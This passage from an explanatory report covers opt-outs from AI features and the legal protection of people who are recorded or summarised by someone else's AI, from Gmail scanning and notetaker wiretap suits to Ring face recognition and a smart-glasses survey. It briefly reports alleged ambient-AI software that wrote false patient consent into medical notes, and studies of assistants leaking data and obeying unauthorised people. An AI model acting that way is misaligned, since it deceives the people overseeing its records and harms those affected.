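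The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) combines proposed amendments with existing rules, and much of it would suit AI features. If someone's opt-out signal conflicts with a setting in their account, the business must follow the signal, though it may ask whether they want to make an exception. It must show them that it has processed the opt-out. If a customer logs in with the signal on and later uses a device without it, the business may not treat the missing signal as a change of mind. After an opt-out, it must wait at least twelve months before asking the person to opt back in.

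An opt-out signal works only if companies act on it. Rijo cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored Global Privacy Control (GPC) in 86% of cases. Those cases aren't necessarily violations, because outsiders can see whether a tracker loads but can't always tell whether the law would count what follows as a sale. Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight* (2025) describes a joint investigation by several states and a settlement with the health publisher Healthline as parts of regulators' crackdown on opt-out tools that didn't work.

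State laws generally apply the Global Privacy Control (GPC) to the sale of data and to targeted advertising, as Gilbert (2026) points out in *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control*. GPC might stop a website from selling someone's data to an AI developer, but it doesn't turn off AI features such as an email provider's summaries of their mail. A similar signal for AI would need more than one on/off setting, because people may want to refuse training on their data but keep translation.

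Firefox's AI controls, which Mozilla added in February 2026, include a single switch that blocks all the browser's generative features and the messages that advertise them. The switch also covers features that Mozilla hasn't released yet, so people don't have to check the settings after every update. They can then allow individual features, such as translation, and Mozilla says updates don't reset their choices. Blocking a feature that runs on the device also removes its downloaded model.

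Firefox's opt-out meets the six requirements much better than Gmail's does, even though few users have turned everything off. A browser maker doesn't control the AI inside websites, so someone who blocks every AI feature in Firefox will still see AI Overviews on Google.

GPC and Firefox's switch protect the person who uses the browser. A company can also take refusals from people who don't use its product, as Google did with Street View in Germany. Before publishing photographs of 20 cities there in November 2010, Google agreed with data protection authorities to let residents have their homes blurred. They could apply online or by post, without an account, and Google had to blur the original images too. About 244,000 households applied, roughly 3% of those in the 20 cities.

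Street View had been national news for months, so far more people knew about this opt-out than know about most settings. Residents could also refuse before anyone saw the pictures. But one tenant's objection blurred a whole apartment building, including the homes of neighbours who didn't mind.

The refusals applied only to Google, and Google did not carry them over when it published new photographs of Germany in 2023. People who still wanted their homes blurred had to apply again, so a household that had refused in 2010 but missed the news in 2023 had its home shown unblurred.

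### Publishers and Google's AI summaries

Publishers face the bundling problem on a larger scale. Google's crawler, the software that collects web pages, supplies both the ordinary search results and the AI summaries above them. A news site that wants to appear in the results but not in the summaries has had three main controls, none of which does exactly that.

The first, Google-Extended, lets a publisher tell Google, through a file on its website, not to use the site's pages to train Gemini models or support answers in the Gemini app. It doesn't affect AI Overviews, because Google treats those as part of Search. In May 2025, a Google DeepMind executive testified in a US antitrust case that Google's search division could train its own AI on pages whose publishers had opted out this way.

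The second control limits the text that Google may show from a page. A publisher can use a "nosnippet" tag to keep the text out of AI Overviews, but the tag also removes the description under the ordinary search link. Readers then see a bare headline among competitors' results that have descriptions, and are probably less likely to click on it. Publishers can apply the restriction to part of a page, which reduces the loss but requires them to choose which passages to withhold. The third control is to leave Google Search altogether, which few publishers can afford.

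Sites that stay in the summaries may also lose readers. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults' browsing in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Summaries may not account for the whole difference, because they tend to appear for questions that a short answer can settle. Google disputes that summaries have greatly reduced traffic and says the clicks they produce are of higher quality.

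A publisher that refuses on its own can't bring those readers back, because Google can write the summary from other sites. The publisher then loses its link in the summary, which still appears above its ordinary result. Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay in, even if all of them would prefer to refuse together.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the authority impose conduct rules on the company. In January 2026 it proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews, and out of training for AI models beyond Search, while staying in the ordinary results. Google replied that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of only the AI features in Search. Such a control would meet the fourth requirement only if Google didn't rank sites lower for using it, which outsiders would find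 hard to check because rankings change constantly.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, without paying them properly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Search. Opening the investigation did not require Google to change anything. Both authorities assume that a publisher can want to appear in Search but not in its AI features, whereas the US court that dismissed publishers' suits in 2026 treated the two as one product.

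## Protecting people who write to or meet with a user

When Gmail summarises emails from a user's brother, the brother has no opt-out of his own. Neither does a patient whose doctor uses AI to write up the visit. Both depend on laws that require their consent or on the courtesy of the person using the AI.

### How an assistant built for one user takes in other people

AI assistants usually assume a single user, whose instructions they follow and whose files they search. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed research on what happens when that assumption fails. They screened 3,470 records and ended up with 58 studies, about two-thirds of them from 2026, which described 118 separate risks. Other people became involved in five ways:

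- Several people use the same assistant, as when a family shares an account or a group of friends plans a trip with one.
- One person's assistant contacts other people, or their assistants, on that person's behalf.
- Users with separate accounts share a cache, a memory or other infrastructure behind the scenes.
- A user's mail, messages or files contain information about someone who doesn't use the assistant. The brother's emails reach Gmail's AI this way.
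- A microphone or camera picks up people around the user, including everyone in a transcribed meeting.

The largest group of risks, 52 of the 118, involved information about one person reaching someone who shouldn't have it. An assistant that reveals a secret in a group chat reveals it to everyone at once, and in one benchmark models leaked more in group chats than in comparable one-to-one conversations. In another study, assistants with access to a user's messages, calendar and documents could infer sensitive facts about the user's friends and relatives by combining scattered details.

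Another 20 risks came from confusion about who was speaking or when to speak. In meeting notes, this could lead an assistant to credit a supplier's offer to the wrong company. Assistants also obeyed people who had no authority over them (21 risks) and made poor plans for groups (17). The remaining eight risks were social. For example, people who shared an account censored their own prompts because the others could read them.

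Researchers have paid much less attention to people who never use the assistant. Of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues coded, 23 belonged to such people. Eight of those roles belonged to people whose information was in a user's files, and 15 to people who were near an assistant's sensors or exposed to its output.

Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks. They had only proposed responses to another 70, and Chen and colleagues found none for the remaining 16. The tested protections for bystanders mostly limit what a device captures, for example by filtering out voices other than its owner's. Researchers had only proposed asking bystanders for consent in real time, letting them opt out and telling them how long a recording will last.

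Some protections also have a privacy cost. An assistant that keeps each person's words separate has to store more about who said what.

The counts show what researchers chose to study, not how often things go wrong. Of the 58 studies, 30 were preprints. Chen and colleagues also didn't search systematically for legal cases, although people without accounts have been litigating this problem since long before chatbots.

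### The people whose email Google scanned

Google used to scan Gmail messages to choose advertisements and build profiles of its users. Gmail's users had accepted terms of service that mentioned the scanning, but the people who wrote to them had not. The first complaint dates from 2010, according to IAPP's *Gmail Wiretapping Litigation Class Action Denied*, and a federal court in California later combined six class actions as *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*. One of the proposed classes covered people across the United States without Gmail accounts who had exchanged emails with Gmail users.

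Google argued that all email users understand that providers scan email, and so consent to scanning when they send a message. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh rejected this argument and let much of the case continue.

In March 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as classes, because some people might have consented by continuing to email after learning about the scanning. ArentFox Schiff's *That Well-Timed Ad Wasn’t Coincidental, Grandma* reports that she called implied consent an "intensely factual question". A court would have had to work out what each person knew, which is unworkable for millions of people with small individual claims. The case ended without a ruling on whether the scanning was lawful.

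Daniel Matera, a San Francisco resident, filed another lawsuit over Google's email scanning in September 2015. He said he had never had a Gmail account and so had never agreed to Google's terms, according to MediaPost's *Judge Nixes Google Settlement Over Email Scans*. Judge Koh, who also heard this case, declined in August 2016 to dismiss it on the merits.

The two sides then proposed a settlement under which Google would scan messages for advertising after delivery instead of in transit. Fortune (2017) reported that the lawyers would get $2.2 million and the people whose email Google had scanned would get nothing. The change of timing was meant to avoid the wiretap laws, which prohibit interception. According to Consumerist's *Judge Says Google Must Do More To Disclose That It Intercepts, Scans* (2017), the reasoning was that Google would not be intercepting a message that had already arrived,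 and that the Gmail user had agreed to the scan.

Koh rejected the deal in March 2017. She found that the proposed notice didn't clearly tell people without Gmail what Google did with their messages. She also doubted that the new timing would make the scanning legal. According to eWeek, the deal would still have let Google scan messages in transit for spam and malware, then use what it learned for advertising.

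That June Google announced that it would stop using the contents of consumer Gmail to personalise advertisements. The parties reached a revised settlement in July, again for $2.2 million, according to Law360's *Matera v. Google LLC*. Koh gave it final approval on February 9, 2018. The dispute was about advertising, although Mealey's' *Google Email-Scanning Class Action Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2018) summarises the settlement as an agreement to stop scanning emails sent to Gmail users. Google's software still scans incoming mail to catch spam and sort messages, and now to summarise them.

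People without accounts therefore helped to end a practice that Gmail's users had formally accepted. But the settlement left the legal question open, and its history shows a weakness in the brother's position. Gmail can summarise a thread after his messages have reached his sister's mailbox, so Google can argue that it does not intercept them. People have a stronger claim when an AI transcribes their words as they speak.

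### Who has to agree to a recording

The federal Wiretap Act lets someone record or intercept a conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. This exception does not apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue).

Some states require everyone on a call to consent to its being recorded. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington among them. Most others, including Texas, New York and Ohio, require only one participant's consent. But a user in Ohio can't rely on that rule if a supplier joins her call from Los Angeles. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied the state's rule to a brokerage whose Atlanta office had recorded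 calls with clients in California.

Most of the AI cases depend on two sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which is part of the state's penal code. Section 631 is about wiretapping. Among other things, it prohibits reading or trying to learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. It also applies to anyone who uses information obtained that way or helps someone else obtain it, so a business that hires an AI vendor can be liable along with the vendor.

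Section 632 prohibits recording a *confidential* communication, or eavesdropping on it with a device, without the consent of all parties. A conversation is confidential if a participant can reasonably expect that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The section applies to in-person and phone conversations, and people can violate it by recording their own conversations. A doctor who secretly records a consultation therefore risks violating section 632, whatever the AI vendor does with the recording.

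A vendor can't necessarily avoid Section 631 by deleting the audio or never saving it, because the section is about learning what people are saying, and software has to do that to produce a transcript.

### Whether the AI company is a third party

Section 631 doesn't treat a participant in a conversation as wiretapping it, so AI companies say that they are only a tool of the participant who uses them. Courts often begin with two older cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played it to other people. The court found no violation, because each party to a call knows that the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in on a call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court held that listening in could break the law even with one party's permission.

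An AI notetaker resembles both a tape recorder and an invited listener. Under the *extension* test, it counts as an extension of the customer unless its vendor uses the conversation for the vendor's own purposes. The standard example is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which a software company recorded what visitors did on a website. The judge compared the company's product to a tape recorder because nobody alleged that the company had used the data for its own purposes.

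Under the *capability* test, the vendor is a third party if it *could* use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) preferred this test for two reasons. Section 631 has a separate clause against using intercepted information, which would add little if interception itself required use, and the court in *Ribas* hadn't asked what the listener meant to do with what he heard.

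Two cases about phone calls applied the capability test to AI. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers objected to Google's AI for call centres. Google replied that it only supplied a tool and didn't train its models on the calls. The judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2025, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned a pizza order. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card number. She thought she was dealing only with Domino's, but she was talking to an AI voice assistant run by ConverseNow, which said on its website that its system learned from millions of calls. ConverseNow argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Judge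 Susan Illston pointed to the card number and let claims under both sections continue.

Illston adopted the capability test, but the complaint would probably have passed the extension test too, because ConverseNow openly used the calls to improve its product. The choice of test matters more when a vendor promises not to train on conversations. That promise is a good defence under the extension test, but under the capability test the vendor may also have to show that it can't use the conversations. This is difficult for any company that processes them on its own servers.

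The capability test fits the wording of section 631 better. It also reflects the speaker's view, since an uninvited listener intrudes whatever they do with what they hear. Taken to its limit, though, the test would make almost every cloud service an eavesdropper. Some judges have avoided that by requiring plaintiffs to give specific reasons for thinking the vendor could use the data. California's Supreme Court has not chosen between the tests, so a business can't safely assume courts will treat its vendor as only a tool.

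### The dental calls, the notetakers and the doctors

The vendors' best result so far is *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, which a federal judge in Illinois dismissed on January 13, 2026 (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). A caller to a dental clinic had objected that RingCentral, which supplied the clinic's phone service, used AI to transcribe calls and analyse callers' mood. The Wiretap Act exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the judge considered the AI analysis essential to an "AI-powered business communications platform". Heartland wasn't liable merely for buying the service, according to JD Supra's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act*.

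This reasoning favors vendors, since a company could widen the exemption by describing AI as part of its core product. But its reach is limited, because the caller sued only under federal law, even though Illinois is an all-party consent state, and the judge left her free to try again.

Otter.ai has done less well. Its notetaker joins video meetings and sends the audio to Otter's servers. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued in August 2025 after another participant's notetaker recorded him, and the court combined his case with three others. The plaintiffs say that Otter also makes voiceprints to recognise speakers and trains its models on the recordings. Otter's privacy policy tells customers to get permission from the other people in the meeting, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Those people are unlikely to have read the policy.

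On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai under the federal Wiretap Act, California's privacy act and Illinois's law on biometric data to continue (MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026)). Otter had argued that it only acts for the host. Lee found it plausible that Otter was a separate eavesdropper because it allegedly kept conversations to develop its own models (Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026)).

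Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some of the privacy claims, mostly with permission to amend them. O'Connell writes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, because calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough. A judge deciding whether to dismiss claims has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved that Otter broke the law. The case now moves towards the exchange of evidence.

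The federal claim is more doubtful, because the host's consent would normally be enough. The plaintiffs rely on the exception for interceptions with a criminal or tortious purpose, and Lee found that theory plausible. If recording without everyone's consent could itself count as the wrongful purpose, the exception would turn the federal one-party rule into an all-party rule wherever state law was stricter. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument if they point to something Otter did afterwards, such as training on the recordings.

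A newer case concerns a notetaker that other participants can't see. Granola captures audio directly from the user's computer instead of sending a bot into the meeting. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026, the plaintiff says that the company advertises this as an advantage and that its notices to other participants are off unless the user enables them. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes another allegation, that Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models on some plans unless the customer opts out. People without accounts can't opt out. In the 2025 suit by Gmail users over Gemini, by contrast, the court refused to consider an injunction partly because the plaintiffs could turn the features off themselves.

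Patients have brought similar claims over "ambient AI", software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare*, in a California state court, the complaint alleges that Sharp recorded visits without consent and that the software then wrote in the notes that patients had been told and had agreed. *Stewart v. Kurien* makes similar claims. Both complaints rely on California's medical confidentiality law as well as its recording law. When Farley and Saladrigas described the cases in May 2026, both were new and the claims were only allegations.

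If the allegation about the notes is true, the false statement in the record is worse than a missing consent form, because it makes it harder for patients to prove that nobody asked them and would mislead a hospital that checked its compliance by reading the notes. A clinician should enter the patient's answer by hand, and the software shouldn't be able to fill it in.

### What an organiser or clinician can do

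An organiser should at least announce the notetaker before it starts. A useful announcement includes the tool's name, what it keeps and who will get the notes. For example, the organiser could say, "I'd like to use Otter to take notes. It will keep the recording for a week, and only the four of us will get the notes. Is that all right with everyone?" This takes a few seconds and may make people more guarded. The organiser has to repeat the announcement when someone joins late, and shouldn't rely on an icon, because people dialling in by phone can't see it.

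Under US wiretap law, someone who stays after a clear announcement has usually consented, but only to what they were told. Taft's *Gmail Data Privacy Class Done In By Predominance* quotes the Gmail case's test for implied consent, which is whether the circumstances show that the person knew about the interception. An announcement also makes it hard to claim under section 632 that the conversation was confidential.

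People who agree to be recorded haven't necessarily agreed to everything a vendor does with the recording. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues she wasn't told that a separate AI company would receive her words and use them to improve its models. If she is right, the usual phone message won't protect businesses whose vendors train on calls. Under the GDPR, silence wouldn't count as consent even to the recording.

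Staying in a recorded meeting is poor evidence of agreement when leaving would be hard. A patient who has waited two months for an appointment won't walk out over an AI notetaker, and a supplier may stay to avoid annoying a customer. An organiser can reasonably treat staying as enough for routine notes among people who could easily object. When the conversation is sensitive or someone would find it hard to leave, the organiser should ask for a clear yes before recording starts.

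Asking for consent works best in private and in advance, such as in the invitation or when a patient checks in, because few people will object alone in front of a group. Asking takes some time, and some people will refuse, which can stop the notes for everyone. It also becomes much harder to ask everyone as a meeting grows. The software could help by not starting until each person has agreed, as Google's paused option for Meet was meant to do. ZwillGen advises vendors either to get consent themselves or to make the product impossible to use without it.

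People can refuse AI note-taking only if they have an alternative. A patient who says no should see the same doctor at the same time, with the doctor typing the notes. The doctor then loses the time the software was supposed to save, so a clinic that books its day assuming everyone will agree makes refusals hard on its own staff. In a meeting, someone can take notes by hand, or the organiser can stop the transcript for the sensitive part. Some tools let every participant pause the transcription and others let only the host do so, which is worth checking before buying one.

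The organiser should also decide when the recording will be deleted. Once someone has corrected the notes, the audio is mostly a liability, although deleting it removes the best evidence if people later disagree about what was said. Clinics have to keep the medical record, but not necessarily the audio. A deletion date is better than a promise to keep data as long as necessary. According to ZwillGen, the plaintiffs in the Otter case say that Otter's policy used such a phrase and counted AI training, which has no obvious end, among the purposes. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but it doesn't make a recording legal if nobody agreed to it.

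Barring the vendor from training on conversations probably gives absent and silent participants the most protection for the least trouble. The customer can often do this with one setting or a contract clause, though it may require a more expensive plan. The vendor loses material for improving its product, but the organiser still gets the notes. Barring training also removes the fact that most hurt ConverseNow and Otter in court, though under the capability test it may not be a complete defence.

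People rarely get a chance to ask the others in an email thread or group chat first, because the messages are already there when someone turns on the assistant. A person who wants to add an assistant to a family chat can ask the group and start a new chat for it, so that it can't read years of old messages. This splits the conversation, and some relatives will forget which chat is which. The woman in Ohio could turn off Gmail's summaries for her brother's sake. If she would rather keep them, she can at least tell him that Google's AI reads the thread, so that he can phone her about their mother instead.

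## Protecting people whom someone else's camera or microphone picks up

People in a meeting can ask what the AI notetaker keeps, but a courier at a stranger's door or a passenger sitting opposite someone in smart glasses may not know that a camera or microphone is picking them up.

### What AI adds to a recording

An ordinary doorbell camera records hours of video that hardly anyone watches. It films the woman in Ohio when she walks home, but a neighbour who wanted to know when she came back last Tuesday would have to sit through the footage. Face recognition lets the neighbour search for a person by name instead. The software measures a face, turns the measurements into a string of numbers called a *face template*, and compares that template with those it already holds.

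Other software, similar to face recognition, guesses people's emotions, age and gender. EFF says it has produced questionable results, and that face recognition itself makes more mistakes with some groups, most prominently dark-skinned women. Companies can also search many households' cameras at once, and all of this can happen before the person notices a camera.

Face recognition also can't be limited to people who agreed to it. Software has to measure a face to check whether it matches a stored one, so a doorbell set up to recognise a grandmother also measures the courier's face.

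### Ring's doorbells

Ring, which Amazon owns, launched its face recognition in the United States in December 2025. The feature is off until the account owner turns it on, according to Ring's *Familiar Faces*. The camera then adds each face it captures clearly to a list of "New Faces", where the owner can name it. If the owner names a face Chris, alerts read "Chris at Front Door", and a filter finds every video of Chris.

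Ring's better cameras recognise faces at up to three or four metres, and its older ones at about two. Someone on the pavement is therefore probably out of range unless the door is close to the street. Face recognition mostly picks up couriers, carers, visitors and neighbours who share a corridor.

Ring deletes an unnamed person's face template after 30 days if the camera hasn't recognised them again. This works for someone who visits once. But a postal worker who comes every week restarts the 30 days each time, so her template can stay for as long as she has the route, even if nobody names her. If the owner deletes it, the camera creates a new one on her next visit.

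Ring says on its own page that it stores profiles in the cloud, although some accounts of the feature say that the data stay on the device. In written answers to EFF, Ring (2025) said that it doesn't use the face data for training. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone besides the camera's owner, Ring replied that it expects customers to obey the law and shows them a reminder that they may need consent. EFF also asked for a promise that the feature would always be off by default, and Ring said only that customers control whether to turn it on.

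Ring doesn't offer face recognition in Illinois, Texas, Quebec or Portland, Oregon, and cites "specific legislation" as the reason. It still sells doorbells there, so they are evidently worth buying without it.

Ring made the opposite choice with Search Party, a feature that looks for lost dogs, and turned it on by default. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* explains that when someone reports a missing dog, AI checks recordings from neighbours' outdoor cameras for a match. The owner of a matching camera gets an alert and decides whether to share the video. Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* quotes a reviewer who found that all her cameras were already taking part. Owners have to turn the feature off separately for each camera, according to Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature*. The search works only if many cameras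 take part, so Ring has a strong reason to start with it on.

Few people seem to have objected until Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026. Many viewers thought the network could look for people as easily as dogs. Within days, Ring ended a partnership with Flock Safety, a company that sells surveillance technology to police. But Search Party had nothing to do with Flock, as Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) points out, so ending the partnership didn't change the feature. In Minnesota, the advertisement set off what Stromberg calls a bipartisan privacy reckoning in *The “Search Party” Backfire*.

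Ring had told EFF months earlier that it had no technical means of finding every camera that had detected a particular person's face. That answers the fear that the system could be used to track people as it stood in 2025, but it doesn't commit Ring to keeping the system that way.

In October 2025, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Amazon that an opt-in for camera owners does nothing for the people they film. He said the system "forces non-consenting bystanders into a biometric database". The complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) quotes his letter. Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, says Ring cameras took his face template when he visited friends and relatives.

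Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the claims. They argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown that the feature processed their own faces, and that general state laws can't create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). The first argument would defeat almost any bystander's claim, because a visitor can't see whether a friend's doorbell has the feature on, and the records that would prove it are on Ring's servers.

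Google faces similar claims over its Nest cameras. Three lawsuits have been combined into one case, according to Levine's *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) reports that in October Apple announced its own doorbell and cameras that can recognise familiar faces.

### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

Unlike a doorbell camera, smart glasses go wherever the wearer goes, and more people are buying them. Shipments of models without a display more than tripled from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025, according to market researchers' figures collected in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026).

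On June 4, 2026, WIRED reported that the app for Meta's glasses contained unreleased face-recognition code called NameTag. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta had added core parts of the code as early as January and that nothing suggested it was switched on. The code appeared to turn a face from the glasses' camera into a template and compare it with profiles on the wearer's phone. Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

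Meta called NameTag "purely exploratory" and said it had made "no final decision", according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), written in September. Removing the code doesn't rule out a later release. A decent argument for releasing it is that a blind wearer, or someone who can't recognise faces, would gain a lot from hearing which friend has walked in. But this use requires face templates only of friends who have agreed, and no record of anyone else.

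Wearers can also do things with the glasses that Meta has chosen not to do. In 2024 two Harvard students fed video from Meta's glasses to a public face-search website and identified strangers within moments.

### When a home camera stops being a household matter

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so a family doesn't need a legal basis to keep a photo album.

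In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice limited the exemption. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put a camera on his house after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. The camera covered his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. One night in 2007, someone shot out a window with a catapult, and the camera recorded two suspects. Ryneš gave the recording to the police, and one of the suspects complained that the filming was unlawful.

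The Court held that using a fixed camera that films a public space, even partly, is not a purely household activity. It was applying the GDPR's predecessor, which contained the same exemption. Ryneš did not automatically have to take the camera down, because the Court accepted that protecting his home and family could be a legitimate interest. But he became a controller and had to meet a controller's duties. An owner in his position should film as little of the street as possible, put up a sign, delete recordings quickly and answer people who ask for their data.

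Recording audio can be harder to justify than recording video. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court considered a man's Ring doorbell and security cameras, some of which could pick up conversations well outside his property. The judge found the audio recording even more intrusive than the video.

Face recognition is even harder to justify. A template used to identify someone is biometric data, which Article 9 protects as strictly as health data. A homeowner in Lyon could probably defend filming her front step, but she would need a visitor's explicit consent to keep a template of his face. The UK has the same rule. Ring launched Familiar Faces there in April 2026, and Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces* describes the feature as "opt-in", although only the owner opts in.

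The law is less clear on smart glasses, because *Ryneš* was about a fixed security camera. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines apply the household exemption to a tourist's holiday video if only friends and family see it, but not if the tourist posts it publicly. Running face recognition on everyone in a café is very different from making a holiday video, but the Court hasn't ruled on it.

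### Written consent in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their face template, why, and for how long, and to get a written release before collecting it. An ordinary photograph doesn't count as biometric data under the act. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, without proving any further harm.

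A doorbell camera can't get a courier's signature before measuring her face, so companies have no practical way to comply with a signed-consent requirement for strangers. That probably explains why Ring doesn't offer face recognition in Illinois and why Google doesn't offer Nest's face detection on cameras there.

A proposed class of people without Ring doorbells sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (IAPP's *Ring sued over Illinois BIPA violations*). In August 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claims that Ring had collected face data from its videos (Miller Shah's *Alarm Bells Ring*). Amazon, which owns Ring, had argued that nobody could identify the people filmed, and a spokesperson said that no Ring product had facial recognition (MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells*). In January 2024 another judge let some biometric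 claims continue against the maker of Eufy cameras, which allegedly distinguished known faces from unknown ones, but dismissed the federal wiretap claim (Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Federal Court Partially Dismisses Wiretapping BIPA Claims Involving Home Security Products* (2024)).

Bystanders who sue do not always win. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man without a Facebook account sued because Facebook had analysed his face in friends' photos. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the numbers Facebook derived from his face couldn't identify him. A doorbell company that discarded strangers' face templates at once could make the same argument. The argument would be much less convincing from a company that keeps the template to recognise the person again and invites the doorbell's owner to add a name.

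The Illinois act also covers voiceprints, so it can apply to home assistants. Users of Amazon's Alexa sued over their voice data, and Amazon replied that they had consented when they set up its Voice ID feature. In 2023 a judge called the question a "close call" and let the case continue, according to Morris, Manning & Martin's *Amazon Alexa Users’ BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss* (2023). A guest talking in the kitchen never goes through that set-up, so if the device made a voiceprint of her, Amazon could not rely on that form of consent.

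### Whether the owner or the manufacturer answers

In Europe, a device's owner and its manufacturer may both have to protect the people it records. The owner is responsible for where a camera points and whether its optional features are on. The manufacturer can't rely on the GDPR's household exemption because, according to its preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing.

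In Illinois, plaintiffs have mostly sued the company, and their success can depend on where it stores the templates. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), a state appeals court rejected claims over face and fingerprint data that stayed on people's own phones, under their control. Those people had chosen to use the feature, so a court might treat bystanders differently. If it treated them the same way, local storage would protect a bystander's template from a breach at the company but leave her with nobody to sue except the wearer. NameTag seems to have been designed for local matching.

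Ring leaves it to the camera's owner to get consent. She can ask her sister, but she can't ask a courier before he comes to the door. Only Ring can change how long the system keeps a stranger's face template, or whether it keeps one at all. Ring should therefore be responsible for how the feature affects people whose consent nobody could get beforehand.

### What bystanders want and what wearers would give

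The law leaves much to the courtesy of whoever has the camera. To measure how far that courtesy is likely to go, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in mainland China for *Mind the Gap*, a paper for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Both groups considered six scenes: a street with travel companions, a shopping mall, a work meeting, a hospital, a party with friends and a gym. On seven-point scales, wearers rated what they would tell people and do to protect them, and bystanders rated what they expected.

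Wearers rated recording as reasonable in every scene, from 5.92 on the street to 4.17 in the gym. Bystanders were more worried than wearers overall (5.07 versus 4.59), and most worried in the gym and the hospital.

The survey covered five kinds of information, such as the purpose of the recording, and five protections, such as blurring faces. Across all the scenes, bystanders asked for significantly more than wearers would give on two of the ten: control over sharing and consent beforehand. The gym produced the widest gaps:

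| In the gym | Bystanders' expectation minus wearers' willingness (points) |
|---|---|
| Control over sharing | 1.04 |
| Knowing what the glasses record | 0.98 |
| Consent beforehand | 0.81 |
| Being notified | 0.71 |
| Knowing the purpose | 0.58 |

Wang and colleagues call the gap a "persistent chasm", which is too strong for differences of about a point or less. The two groups broadly agreed on most of the ten items. They disagreed over whether the bystander gets a say before the recording and over where it goes afterwards, which are the things that would let a bystander refuse.

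Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about being recorded. Most would avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop. In the work meeting, 35% said they would accept being recorded, compared with 10% to 15% in the other scenes.

These figures describe people who know about the recording, because the survey told them about it. Someone who hasn't noticed the glasses can't avoid them. People also tend to be braver in a questionnaire than in front of a stranger. Only 23.3% of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses, so most were guessing about their own conduct too. More than 80% of participants had a degree, and all lived in one country with its own privacy norms and a fast-growing market for the glasses, so the gaps may well be larger or smaller elsewhere.

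### Who does the work of protecting bystanders

In the second part of the study, ten researchers and designers each sat down with an experienced wearer to assess twelve protective technologies. Nobody took part specifically as a bystander, and with ten people on each side the ratings are only a rough guide. What they rated most usefully differs in who has to do something:

| Protection | Who does the work | Rating for privacy, out of 7 (researchers / wearers) | Main weakness |
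|---|---|---|---|
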